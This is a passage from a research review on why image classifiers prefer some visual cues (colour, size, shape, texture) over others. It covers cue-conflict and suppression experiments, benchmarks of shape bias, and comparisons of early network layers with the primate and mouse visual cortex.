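A network can compute this with a single linear layer. Texture takes an extra step, because common models of texture multiply the responses of local filters and average the products over the image. Recognising an object takes a series of such steps, from edges to parts to the whole.

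Deza and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10. A fully connected network with one hidden layer estimated the average colour of an image more accurately than a deep convolutional network did. Convolutional networks had a small advantage for texture and a large one for objects. Average colour is therefore simple enough that depth and convolution don't help.

This account explains why colour comes first but not why shape came before texture in Trifeature. The images may have made shape easier to encode. Naming one of ten clean outlines is much easier than recognising a dog, while the textures were fine patterns at random angles, which untrained filters may not separate well. Scale might have come before shape in the card-sorting test for a similar reason. A larger object on a black background lights up more pixels, so a simple sum of pixel values is a good indication of its size.

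Once a simple feature is readable, later layers can pass it on with little change. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found that simple features in a ResNet-50 tend to travel through residual connections, which bypass a layer by adding its input directly to its output. These connections can't be the main reason networks prefer simple cues, because AlexNet has none and showed the same order in Trifeature.

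### Do cues with short descriptions win?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each cue. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. No method can calculate it in general, so as a substitute they trained ResNet20 networks of different widths to label the images by one cue and looked for the smallest network with a training error below 1%.

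| Cue | Rank in ResNet20's preferences | Parameters needed | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

Complexity could affect the choice because simple rules correspond to more settings of the weights. Earlier theoretical work gives an upper limit on the probability that random weights produce a particular function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$:

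$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $a$ positive, so each extra bit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor. If many more settings of the weights produce a colour rule than an orientation rule, training is more likely to end at a colour rule.

The last column of the table comes from a test of this idea. Scimeca and colleagues started with a network that relied on one cue, added random changes to its weights, and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. They measured how large the changes had to be before the network stopped using its original cue. The size of these changes indicates the size of the cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads to that cue. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large changes, while networks that relied on other cues gradually switched to colour.

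The basin sizes support the explanation for colour and orientation, but they rank shape ahead of scale, whereas ResNet20 prefers scale to shape. The parameter counts fit the preferences better, but they were measured on the same kind of network whose preferences they are supposed to explain. They show that ResNet20 prefers cues that small versions of it can learn, but not what makes those cues learnable.

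### Signal strength and noise

A preference for colour could also come from the way researchers draw the images. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, argue that networks prefer cues with a stronger signal, meaning those that cover more pixels, and cues with less noise. In their account, networks have no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

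Wolff and Wolff drew ten features on black backgrounds: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class combined two of these features in one picture. They trained ResNet-18 networks on nine sets of five classes, which together covered all 45 pairs of features. Suppose one class contains a plus sign and a red circle, and another contains a triangle and a blue circle. A test image with the plus sign and the blue circle shows which of the two the network follows. They scored each feature by how often the networks chose its class when it appeared in a test image.

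One shape, one colour and one texture were large, another of each was small, and the rest were medium-sized. The networks preferred the large features, whatever their type. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed. Among features with similar numbers of pixels, the networks showed no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture.

The researchers then held the pixel counts constant and varied three sources of noise for the blue circle. Its score fell steadily as they made its hue vary more between images, and as they left it out of more of its class's training images. When they shifted its colour towards green, the scores of both the blue and the green circle fell. The card-sorting test may therefore have favoured colour, because it used white, red, green and blue, which are about as distinct as colours can be. With three similar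 shades of blue, the networks might have chosen scale over colour.

The pixel-count account is harder to apply when all the cues belong to one object, as in Trifeature. A filled square 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels that show its colour but only about 400 on its outline, which could explain why colour beat shape. But texture also covers all 10,000 pixels, and it lost to shape. Wolff and Wolff's account could explain this result only by noise, such as the random angles of the textures, and nobody has measured whether that noise is large enough. Pixel count may matter for photographs too, since *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that texture covers more of the image than shape does in a common test of texture bias.

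### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues controlled predictivity and availability separately. They generated examples with a label $y$ of −1 or 1 and two cues, $z_s$ and $z_c$, whose signs tend to match the label's. A cue's predictivity is the probability of a match.

One way to raise a cue's availability is amplification. Each input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

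where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplifications. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the first cue larger in the input without making it a better guide to the label. Another way to change availability is nesting, which passes a cue through layers of a random network so that it becomes harder to recover.

Amplifying a cue does not affect an ideal classifier, because if the cue becomes 64 times larger, the classifier can make its weight 64 times smaller. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the ideal classifier would rely on each cue, and defined a network's bias as how much more it relies on the more available cue than the ideal classifier would.

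When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified cue. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLUs produced a clear one. Amplifying a cue increases its variance, so these results add to the earlier finding that networks learn high-variance features first. In a linear network, the weaker cue can eventually catch up, but nonlinear networks kept the bias after training.

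Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and varied the areas of the two shapes. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its relative size increased. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive. A general preference for colour couldn't explain this result, because both cues were colours.

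They also trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from land birds in pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. The bird predicted the label with 99% reliability, yet the network relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Its accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. So size and colour affect which cue a network uses in realistic pictures too.

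### The kernel explanation

To explain why nonlinear networks have this bias, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn. In such a network, each weight changes so little during training that the network behaves like a simpler method called kernel regression. This method predicts a new example's label from the labels of similar training examples, using a fixed function, the kernel, to measure similarity.

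Hermann and colleagues calculated how strongly the predictions depend on the scale of each cue. In a linear network, they depend equally on both. In a ReLU network with two layers, they depend more on the first cue whenever

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

where $a$ is a cue's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. More predictive cues have a larger $\mu$, which is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 0.84 for 0.8. The less predictive cue therefore has more influence once its amplification is more than about 1.5 times that of the other.

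The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. When the researchers measured sensitivity by taking successive derivatives, the two cues first differed at the ninth derivative. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve and assumes that examples of the same class vary very little.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* removes the last assumption and finds that linear networks can also favour one cue. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the training examples differ between classes only along one direction, the shortcut, and the rest differ only along another. If the class averages are 1 unit from zero and the examples vary around them with variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear weight for the direction that separates a fraction $p$ of the examples is

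$$w = \frac{p}{\sigma^2 + p}$$

| Variance within each group | Weight on shortcut ($p = 0.8$) | Weight on other cue ($p = 0.2$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 2.67 |

When there is very little variance, the weights are nearly equal, which is why the bias didn't appear under the earlier assumption. The two results don't really conflict, because Hermann and colleagues define bias as a departure from the ideal classifier, and the weights in this table are already the best a linear network can do with unequal groups. These weights reflect how many examples each cue helps with, which is closer to predictivity than to availability.

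The availability score from the first section is also based on the kernel. The score is higher when a set of labels more closely matches the patterns that the kernel learns fastest. When the researchers added a patch to the corner of handwritten digits as a cue, its availability increased as they enlarged it from 1 to 7 pixels wide. For pictures of birds and faces, the shortcut also had a higher availability than the correct label, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers identified the shortcut from the trained network's predictions.

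Colour can score highly by this kind of measure simply because it accounts for much of the variation between images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used images of digits in which 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 90% from 5 to 9 were green. The two strongest principal components of the images mostly captured colour, and they still did after the researchers transformed the images with the neural tangent kernel.

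### Training history can change the choice

The features that a network has already learned affect which cue it adopts next. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the object's class, while the object always matched the label. They trained two convolutional networks from scratch and fitted linear classifiers to seven frozen representations, most of them from networks pretrained on large image collections. In the test images, the texture and the object belonged to different classes.

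| Texture matched the label | Frozen: chose object | Frozen: chose texture | From scratch: chose object | From scratch: chose texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The networks trained from scratch followed the texture more often than the object even when the texture matched the label only half the time. They also recognised objects poorly, with just 30.5% accuracy when the texture carried no information. The frozen representations already made objects easy to read, and the classifiers fitted to them mostly followed the object until the texture became perfectly reliable. This fits the idea that networks tend to choose features that are easy to read at the start of training, except that here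 the starting point comes from earlier training instead of random weights.

Early training with an unreliable texture didn't protect the networks for long. After one more pass through images with a highly predictive texture, the networks in the first row chose the texture 82.7% of the time, and after 48 passes they always did.

Architecture changed the size of the effect. Park and colleagues trained small networks on digits with perfectly predictive textures. When digit and texture disagreed, a convolutional network identified 3.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 48.0% for an attention-based network. Lampinen and colleagues found that architecture, training algorithm and task can interact to weaken or reverse the usual advantage of easy features in a network's activity.

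### How people choose

People learning new categories are much less flexible than networks. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) invented five categories of object, each made of coloured patches arranged in five bars. The arrangement of the bars was the object's shape, which predicted its category. A second cue also predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, this was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw each image for one second. The researchers also took a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on the same images.

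When shape and a second cue were both perfectly reliable, people relied on shape in the first three experiments. They did no better than chance on test images that contained only the second cue. The ResNet-50 learned something about shape but relied more on the second cue. The researchers then made shape informative in only 80% of the training images while keeping the second cue perfectly reliable. People still relied on shape, but the network switched almost entirely to the second cue.

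The colour of the whole figure was the exception. When this colour and shape were both perfectly reliable cues, 13 people relied mainly on the colour and 12 on shape. When shape was less reliable, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape. Hardly anyone used both, although an ideal learner would have.

Training the network to prefer shape beforehand didn't make it behave like people. Malhotra and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with altered textures, which encourages networks to use shape. It still followed the second cue when that cue was more reliable, even with every layer except the last frozen.

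A further experiment removed shape as a cue. People then reached 98.7% accuracy using the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% using the size of the patches. They stayed at about 20%, the level of guessing, when they had to use the colour of one bar or the position of one patch. The network learned all four cues. Telling people what to look for, giving them three seconds per image and paying them more didn't help with the two cues they failed to learn.

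Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limited memory is the reason. To learn which bar's colour matters, a person has to remember five colours from each image and compare them with earlier ones, whereas a network has no such limit. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because people saw a few hundred images once each, while the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until it stopped improving. The researchers accept that people might switch to a more reliable cue with much more practice, at least for the size of the patches.

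## Do networks trained on photographs prefer texture to shape?

When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually name the object that matches the texture, while people name the one that matches the shape. Yet in ordinary photographs, weakening the contours of small parts reduces a standard network's accuracy far more than weakening texture does. These results differ partly because the experiments measure different things and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as texture.

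### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. Four trained networks classified all of these photographs correctly.

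To combine two photographs, the researchers used style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network responds to it in two required ways. The new image has to excite the same units in the same places as the object photograph does. It also has to match the texture photograph in the average product of every pair of units' responses:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

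Here $F_i(p)$ is the response of unit $i$ at position $p$, and $N$ is the number of positions. If one unit responds to stripes and another to orange, their product is large wherever orange stripes appear. The average of this product over all positions stays the same when the stripes move, so it describes the texture but not the arrangement.

Ten people saw each of the 1,280 combined images for about 200 milliseconds, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers counted the answers that matched the shape, $n_s$, and those that matched the texture, $n_t$, and ignored the rest:

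$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The score leaves out how often an observer chose neither the shape nor the texture answer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that both people and networks found many of the images hard to recognise.

The researchers also tested black silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. Networks did much worse than people on these, though both recognised greyscale photographs almost perfectly. This fits a preference for texture, but the networks had not been trained on drawings and might have failed for that reason alone. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces the problem.

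### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture causes the bias by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs that had each been given the style of a randomly chosen painting. Shape still predicted the label in these images, but texture no longer did. The trained network had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs, so the architecture allows a network to prefer shape.

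The researchers also trained BagNets, modified ResNets whose units each take input from only a small patch of the image. The table shows how often the correct label was among each network's five best guesses when training and test images were of the same kind.

| Network | Largest visible patch | Ordinary photographs | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |
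| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network can classify most ImageNet photographs from patches far too small to contain an object's outline, so it has little need to learn whole shapes. Such patches are not enough to classify stylised images. Features learned from stylised images also transfer better. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 82.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while one trained on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylised images.

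### Where the texture bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested whether networks prefer texture because shape is harder to learn. They trained copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shapes and textures, some to name the shape and others to name the texture. With large letters made of small ones, both architectures learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and training. The networks also learned shape from cue-conflict images, but the comparison with texture is less clear there because nobody knows how accurately an ideal classifier could recover each feature.

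Because networks can learn shape easily, the researchers looked for the cause of the texture preference in ImageNet training itself. One cause was that networks usually train on random pieces of photographs, each covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and enlarged to full size. A random piece of a cat photograph may leave out the head and legs but will probably still show fur, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. When the researchers always used the central part of the photograph instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. It also rose in the three other architectures they tried.

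Another cause was the lack of variety in lighting and sharpness. The researchers randomly changed the colours of the training images, blurred them and added noise. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. The middle columns give the share of all cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape or by texture.

| Training | Shape bias | Chose shape | Chose texture | ImageNet accuracy |
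|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour changes | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to more images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network came to prefer shape without training on any stylised images. It chose the correct shape more than three times as often as before, so its shape bias didn't rise merely because it got worse at recognising textures. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture is useful for classifying ImageNet. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes a similar approach, with training images modelled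 on what people see as their vision develops.

Architecture mattered less. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention between nearby positions changed its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Training without labels doesn't seem to increase shape bias by itself. A network trained without labels, using a method called SimCLR, had a shape bias of 37.0%, but SimCLR also changes the colours of images and blurs them, and a network trained with labels and the same image changes scored 40.4%.

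As described in the first section, probes could recover shape from networks that preferred texture. But their accuracy for shape fell across AlexNet's final layers, and in ResNet-50 it fell when the network averaged its last activations over all positions. The steps that turn features into a label therefore seem to discard some information about shape.

### How much of each layer carries shape and texture

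In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues estimated how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They made five versions of each photograph in a set, each with a different texture, then paired images that shared either a shape or a texture. For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its responses to the two images across many pairs. A unit that responds to outlines regardless of texture has a high correlation for pairs with the same shape. They added up the correlations in each layer and converted the totals into shares for shape, texture and everything else.

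The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 networks, whose layers form five groups called stages.

| Stage | Trained on photographs: shape | Texture | Trained on stylised images: shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

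Training on stylised images changed little before the fourth stage, so the early features seem to suit both photographs and stylised images. The conversion assigns some share of every layer to shape and texture, even if no unit encodes them, so the differences between rows and networks are more informative than the percentages themselves. The shift from texture towards shape during training, mentioned in the first section, was clear in the last stage of the network and happened faster with stylised images.

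Islam and colleagues also trained a small network to mark an object's silhouette from a frozen ResNet-50's activations. They scored the overlap between the marked area and the true one, averaged over object and background. The score reached 97% of its final value after 10 of the ResNet-50's 90 training passes through ImageNet, so by this measure networks learn to encode most silhouette information early in training.

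The five stages of the trained network scored 44.7, 52.7, 59.6, 70.8 and 70.6. The amount of shape information in the early stages surprised the researchers. However, the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 scored 48.0, more than the first stage of the trained one, so random filters may preserve nearly as much shape information. A network can also find an animal's silhouette from the difference in texture between fur and grass. On stylised images, where such differences are unreliable, the network trained on photographs scored only 45.7, while the one trained on stylised images scored 60.3.

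### Contours of parts and whole arrangements

A preference for "shape" can refer to local or global shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested these separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They rearranged the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly.

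*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, describes what led to this test. The networks had failed to recognise outline drawings and glass figurines but had recognised some silhouettes, and their pattern of errors suggested that they used pieces of contour rather than whole shapes.

Baker and colleagues also filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. A VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability for 23 of the images and the shape's label for 17. Those 17 included 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The network's top label matched the shape for only five images and the texture for only four. The preference for texture was much weaker than with style transfer, but 40 images and one network are limited evidence.

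Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested networks' use of global shape with more natural pictures. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A network scored a point only if it recognised both objects. With nine categories, guessing would get both right for 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

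Training on stylised images raised networks' shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on their scores for these pairs. A network can therefore have a high shape bias without learning to use the whole arrangement. It could rely on the contours of parts, or ignore texture.

Some of the 86 trained networks came close to human scores, so not all deep networks are weak on whole arrangements. The best were transformers trained without labels or with captions. A transformer trained on labels recognised both objects in 23.6% of pairs, while one of the same size trained on captions did so in 77.8%, although the two had similar accuracy on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in one layer at a time in DINOv2, one of the high-scoring transformers. The score dropped sharply when each patch could draw information only from patches up to two steps away, most of all when the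 restriction was in the middle layers, but barely changed when each patch could draw only on more distant patches.

Convolutional networks can learn spatial relations too, if the task requires them. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on sketches, photographs of animals, and ImageNet. For each set, they proceeded as follows:

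1. They trained a network whose units could see only small patches, such as 11 or 23 pixels wide, and froze it.
2. They fed its final activations to a second network that could combine information from the whole image, and trained that.
3. They repeated the second step with the activations moved to different positions, using the same rearrangement for every image.

The second network improved accuracy greatly on sketches but only slightly on animals and ImageNet. With rearranged activations, the gain shrank for sketches and disappeared for animals and ImageNet. The networks had therefore learned how distant parts fit together, mainly where the images had no texture to rely on.

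The same held for individual classes within ImageNet. Scrambling the positions at test time had little effect on the recognition of zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, but greatly impaired that of water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. Even for sketches, however, letting the first network see patches wider than 47 pixels helped little. Such a patch covers about 4% of the image, so the networks seem to depend more on medium-sized parts than on complete outlines.

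### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues identify three faults in the cue-conflict experiment:

- The texture also carries colour and pieces of contour. One boat in the images has the texture of chairs, for example, and the chairs' edges remain visible.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more evidence for the texture's label than for the shape's.
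- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to respond to shape.

The first fault is partly a matter of definition. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern with similar statistics everywhere as a texture, and some of their texture photographs show many copies of an object, such as rows of bottles. They would therefore treat a small bottle as part of a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would treat its contour as local shape. Burgert and colleagues didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with words in place of the icons, so it is unknown how much the icons matter.

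Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories, instead of setting features against each other. They shuffled tiles in a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and in a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They removed colour by converting images to greyscale, and reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words, with a "not clear" option.

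The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept. "Standard" and "modern" refer to the training procedure of the ResNet-50.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With less texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
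| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Every network lost the most accuracy when the 6 by 6 shuffle disrupted local shape. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, so the large difference between their results comes from training. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had modern training and did as badly as the standard ResNet-50, so architecture or size may matter as well. CLIP's results were closest to people's. The ordinary vision transformer's results were much like the modern ResNet-50's, which counts against the idea that attention by itself makes a network prefer shape.

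### Can the two experiments be reconciled?

A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still depend more on shape in the suppression test. One reason is that the suppression methods differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Suppose a network gets 3 points of evidence from texture and 2 from shape. It will follow texture in every conflict. But the filter removes 0.48 × 3 ≈ 1.4 points of texture evidence and the shuffle removes 0.82 × 2 ≈ 1.6 points of shape evidence, so the network appears to rely more on shape. The texture and shape measurements are in different units, so researchers can't simply correct for the difference.

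Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of the false edges between shuffled tiles by drawing the tile boundaries from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original.

| Network | Grid | Boundaries only | Shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

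On the finer grid, the boundaries alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy almost in half. They also interrupt a few real contours, but false edges are probably a good part of the reason the network scored only 28% in the main test. False edges can't be the whole reason, because shuffling lowered accuracy much more than the boundaries alone did. They also can't explain why modern training helps, since the boundaries on the 8 by 8 grid lowered the accuracy of both ResNet-50 networks about equally.

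Shuffling may also damage texture. The tiles in a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts break up any pattern with larger elements, such as the patches on a giraffe. Burgert and colleagues report that shuffling preserves texture perfectly, but they measured only fine detail and contrast within 11-pixel-wide windows. They also capped both measurements at the level of the original image, so they couldn't detect fine detail added by false edges. Farahat and colleagues avoided these problems by scrambling activations instead of pixels, and they too found that the importance of arrangement varies greatly between classes.

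The choice of photographs made texture look less important than it is for ImageNet as a whole. The researchers mostly picked images that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, and the 16 categories are broad. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy kept after filtering was 62%, compared with 80% in the main test. The average kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle was 24%, so local shape still mattered more than texture overall, as it did in 88% of the classes.

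### A newer benchmark

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object that people often can't tell what the cue-conflict images show. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.29 about the textures and 0.73 about the shapes. If people can't recognise the textures in these images, their preference for shape is unsurprising.

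The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, on average they named the correct shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the correct texture in 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When they could choose only from the benchmark's categories, they named the correct shape in 20% and the correct texture in 30%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

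Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images, each showing either a shape without texture or a texture without an object's outline. Ten categories, such as clocks, test shape, and ten others, such as brain coral, test texture. A network ranks all its possible labels, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct label:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

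A correct label scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.01 in hundredth. Unlike shape bias, this score distinguishes a network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures from one that recognises 8% and 2%.

By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape and texture. Texture accounted for 49% of its combined sensitivity, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, greater sensitivity to either cue tended to go with higher accuracy on ImageNet. The two cues therefore do not trade off in the way that a single bias score implies.

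The even balance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and colleagues chose categories whose shapes or textures both people and networks could recognise, and a different choice could have shifted the result towards shape or texture. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it confirmed their expectations about each training method. No image contains both cues, so the test measures how well a network can use each one, not which it relies on when they conflict.

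### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests on other kinds of image, using the same architecture, a ResNet-50, and similar basic training. Networks trained on medical images generally depended most on colour, except those trained on a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Reducing texture made networks worse at classifying tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on how well they classified skin lesions and retinas.

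Networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended much more on texture, and less on local shape, than networks trained on everyday photographs, probably because farmland and housing have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline. Pretraining the satellite networks on ImageNet shifted them slightly towards shape and made them less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour.

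## How closely do early network layers match the early visual cortex?

Researchers compare early network layers with the early visual cortex in three ways. They check whether a layer's filters look like the receptive fields of cells in V1, whether its units, as a population, have similar tuning to those cells, and whether its activations can predict the responses of recorded cells. A network can match the brain in one of these ways but not in another.

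### Similar filters

The Gabor filters in many first layers look like the receptive fields of V1 cells. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, of which 14,504 responded reliably to repeated images. Their linear receptive fields were Gabor-like and similar to those reported for monkeys.

A linear receptive field is the set of weights, or filter, for which a weighted sum of an image's pixels best predicts a cell's responses. A first-layer unit computes such a sum, but a cell may do something more complicated. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, fitted one filter to each of 166 cells in monkey V1. The filters explained only 16.3% of the image-dependent variation in the cells' responses. A network could therefore have the right filters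 and still respond to photographs quite differently from V1.

### Similar tuning to textures

Cells in V2, the area after V1, respond more to natural-looking textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies. Cells in V1 show no such preference on average. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, looked for the same change between the first two layers of AlexNet. If a unit's response is $r_t$ to textures and $r_n$ to noise, its modulation index is

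$$M = \frac{r_t - r_n}{r_t + r_n}$$

Responses of 12 to textures and 8 to noise, for example, give an index of 0.2.

| System | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey cortex (V1, then V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| AlexNet, trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, random weights in second layer only | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet, random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The difference between AlexNet's stages disappears when its weights are random, so it must come from training. But the match with V2 is looser than the averages suggest, because the textures with the strongest effect in AlexNet were not those with the strongest effect in V2. Laskar and colleagues were able to select 103 second-layer units whose averages for all 15 textures closely matched V2. A good fit is easier to find with many units to choose from, although the same procedure failed with first-layer units.

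### How simple features rise and fall with depth

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured how much single units in VGG-16 reveal about four features of the image patch in their receptive field. The features were luminance (average brightness), contrast, the main orientation, and corners, which they defined as the two strongest orientations taken together. They showed the network 1,500 ImageNet photographs and calculated

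$$U = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}$$

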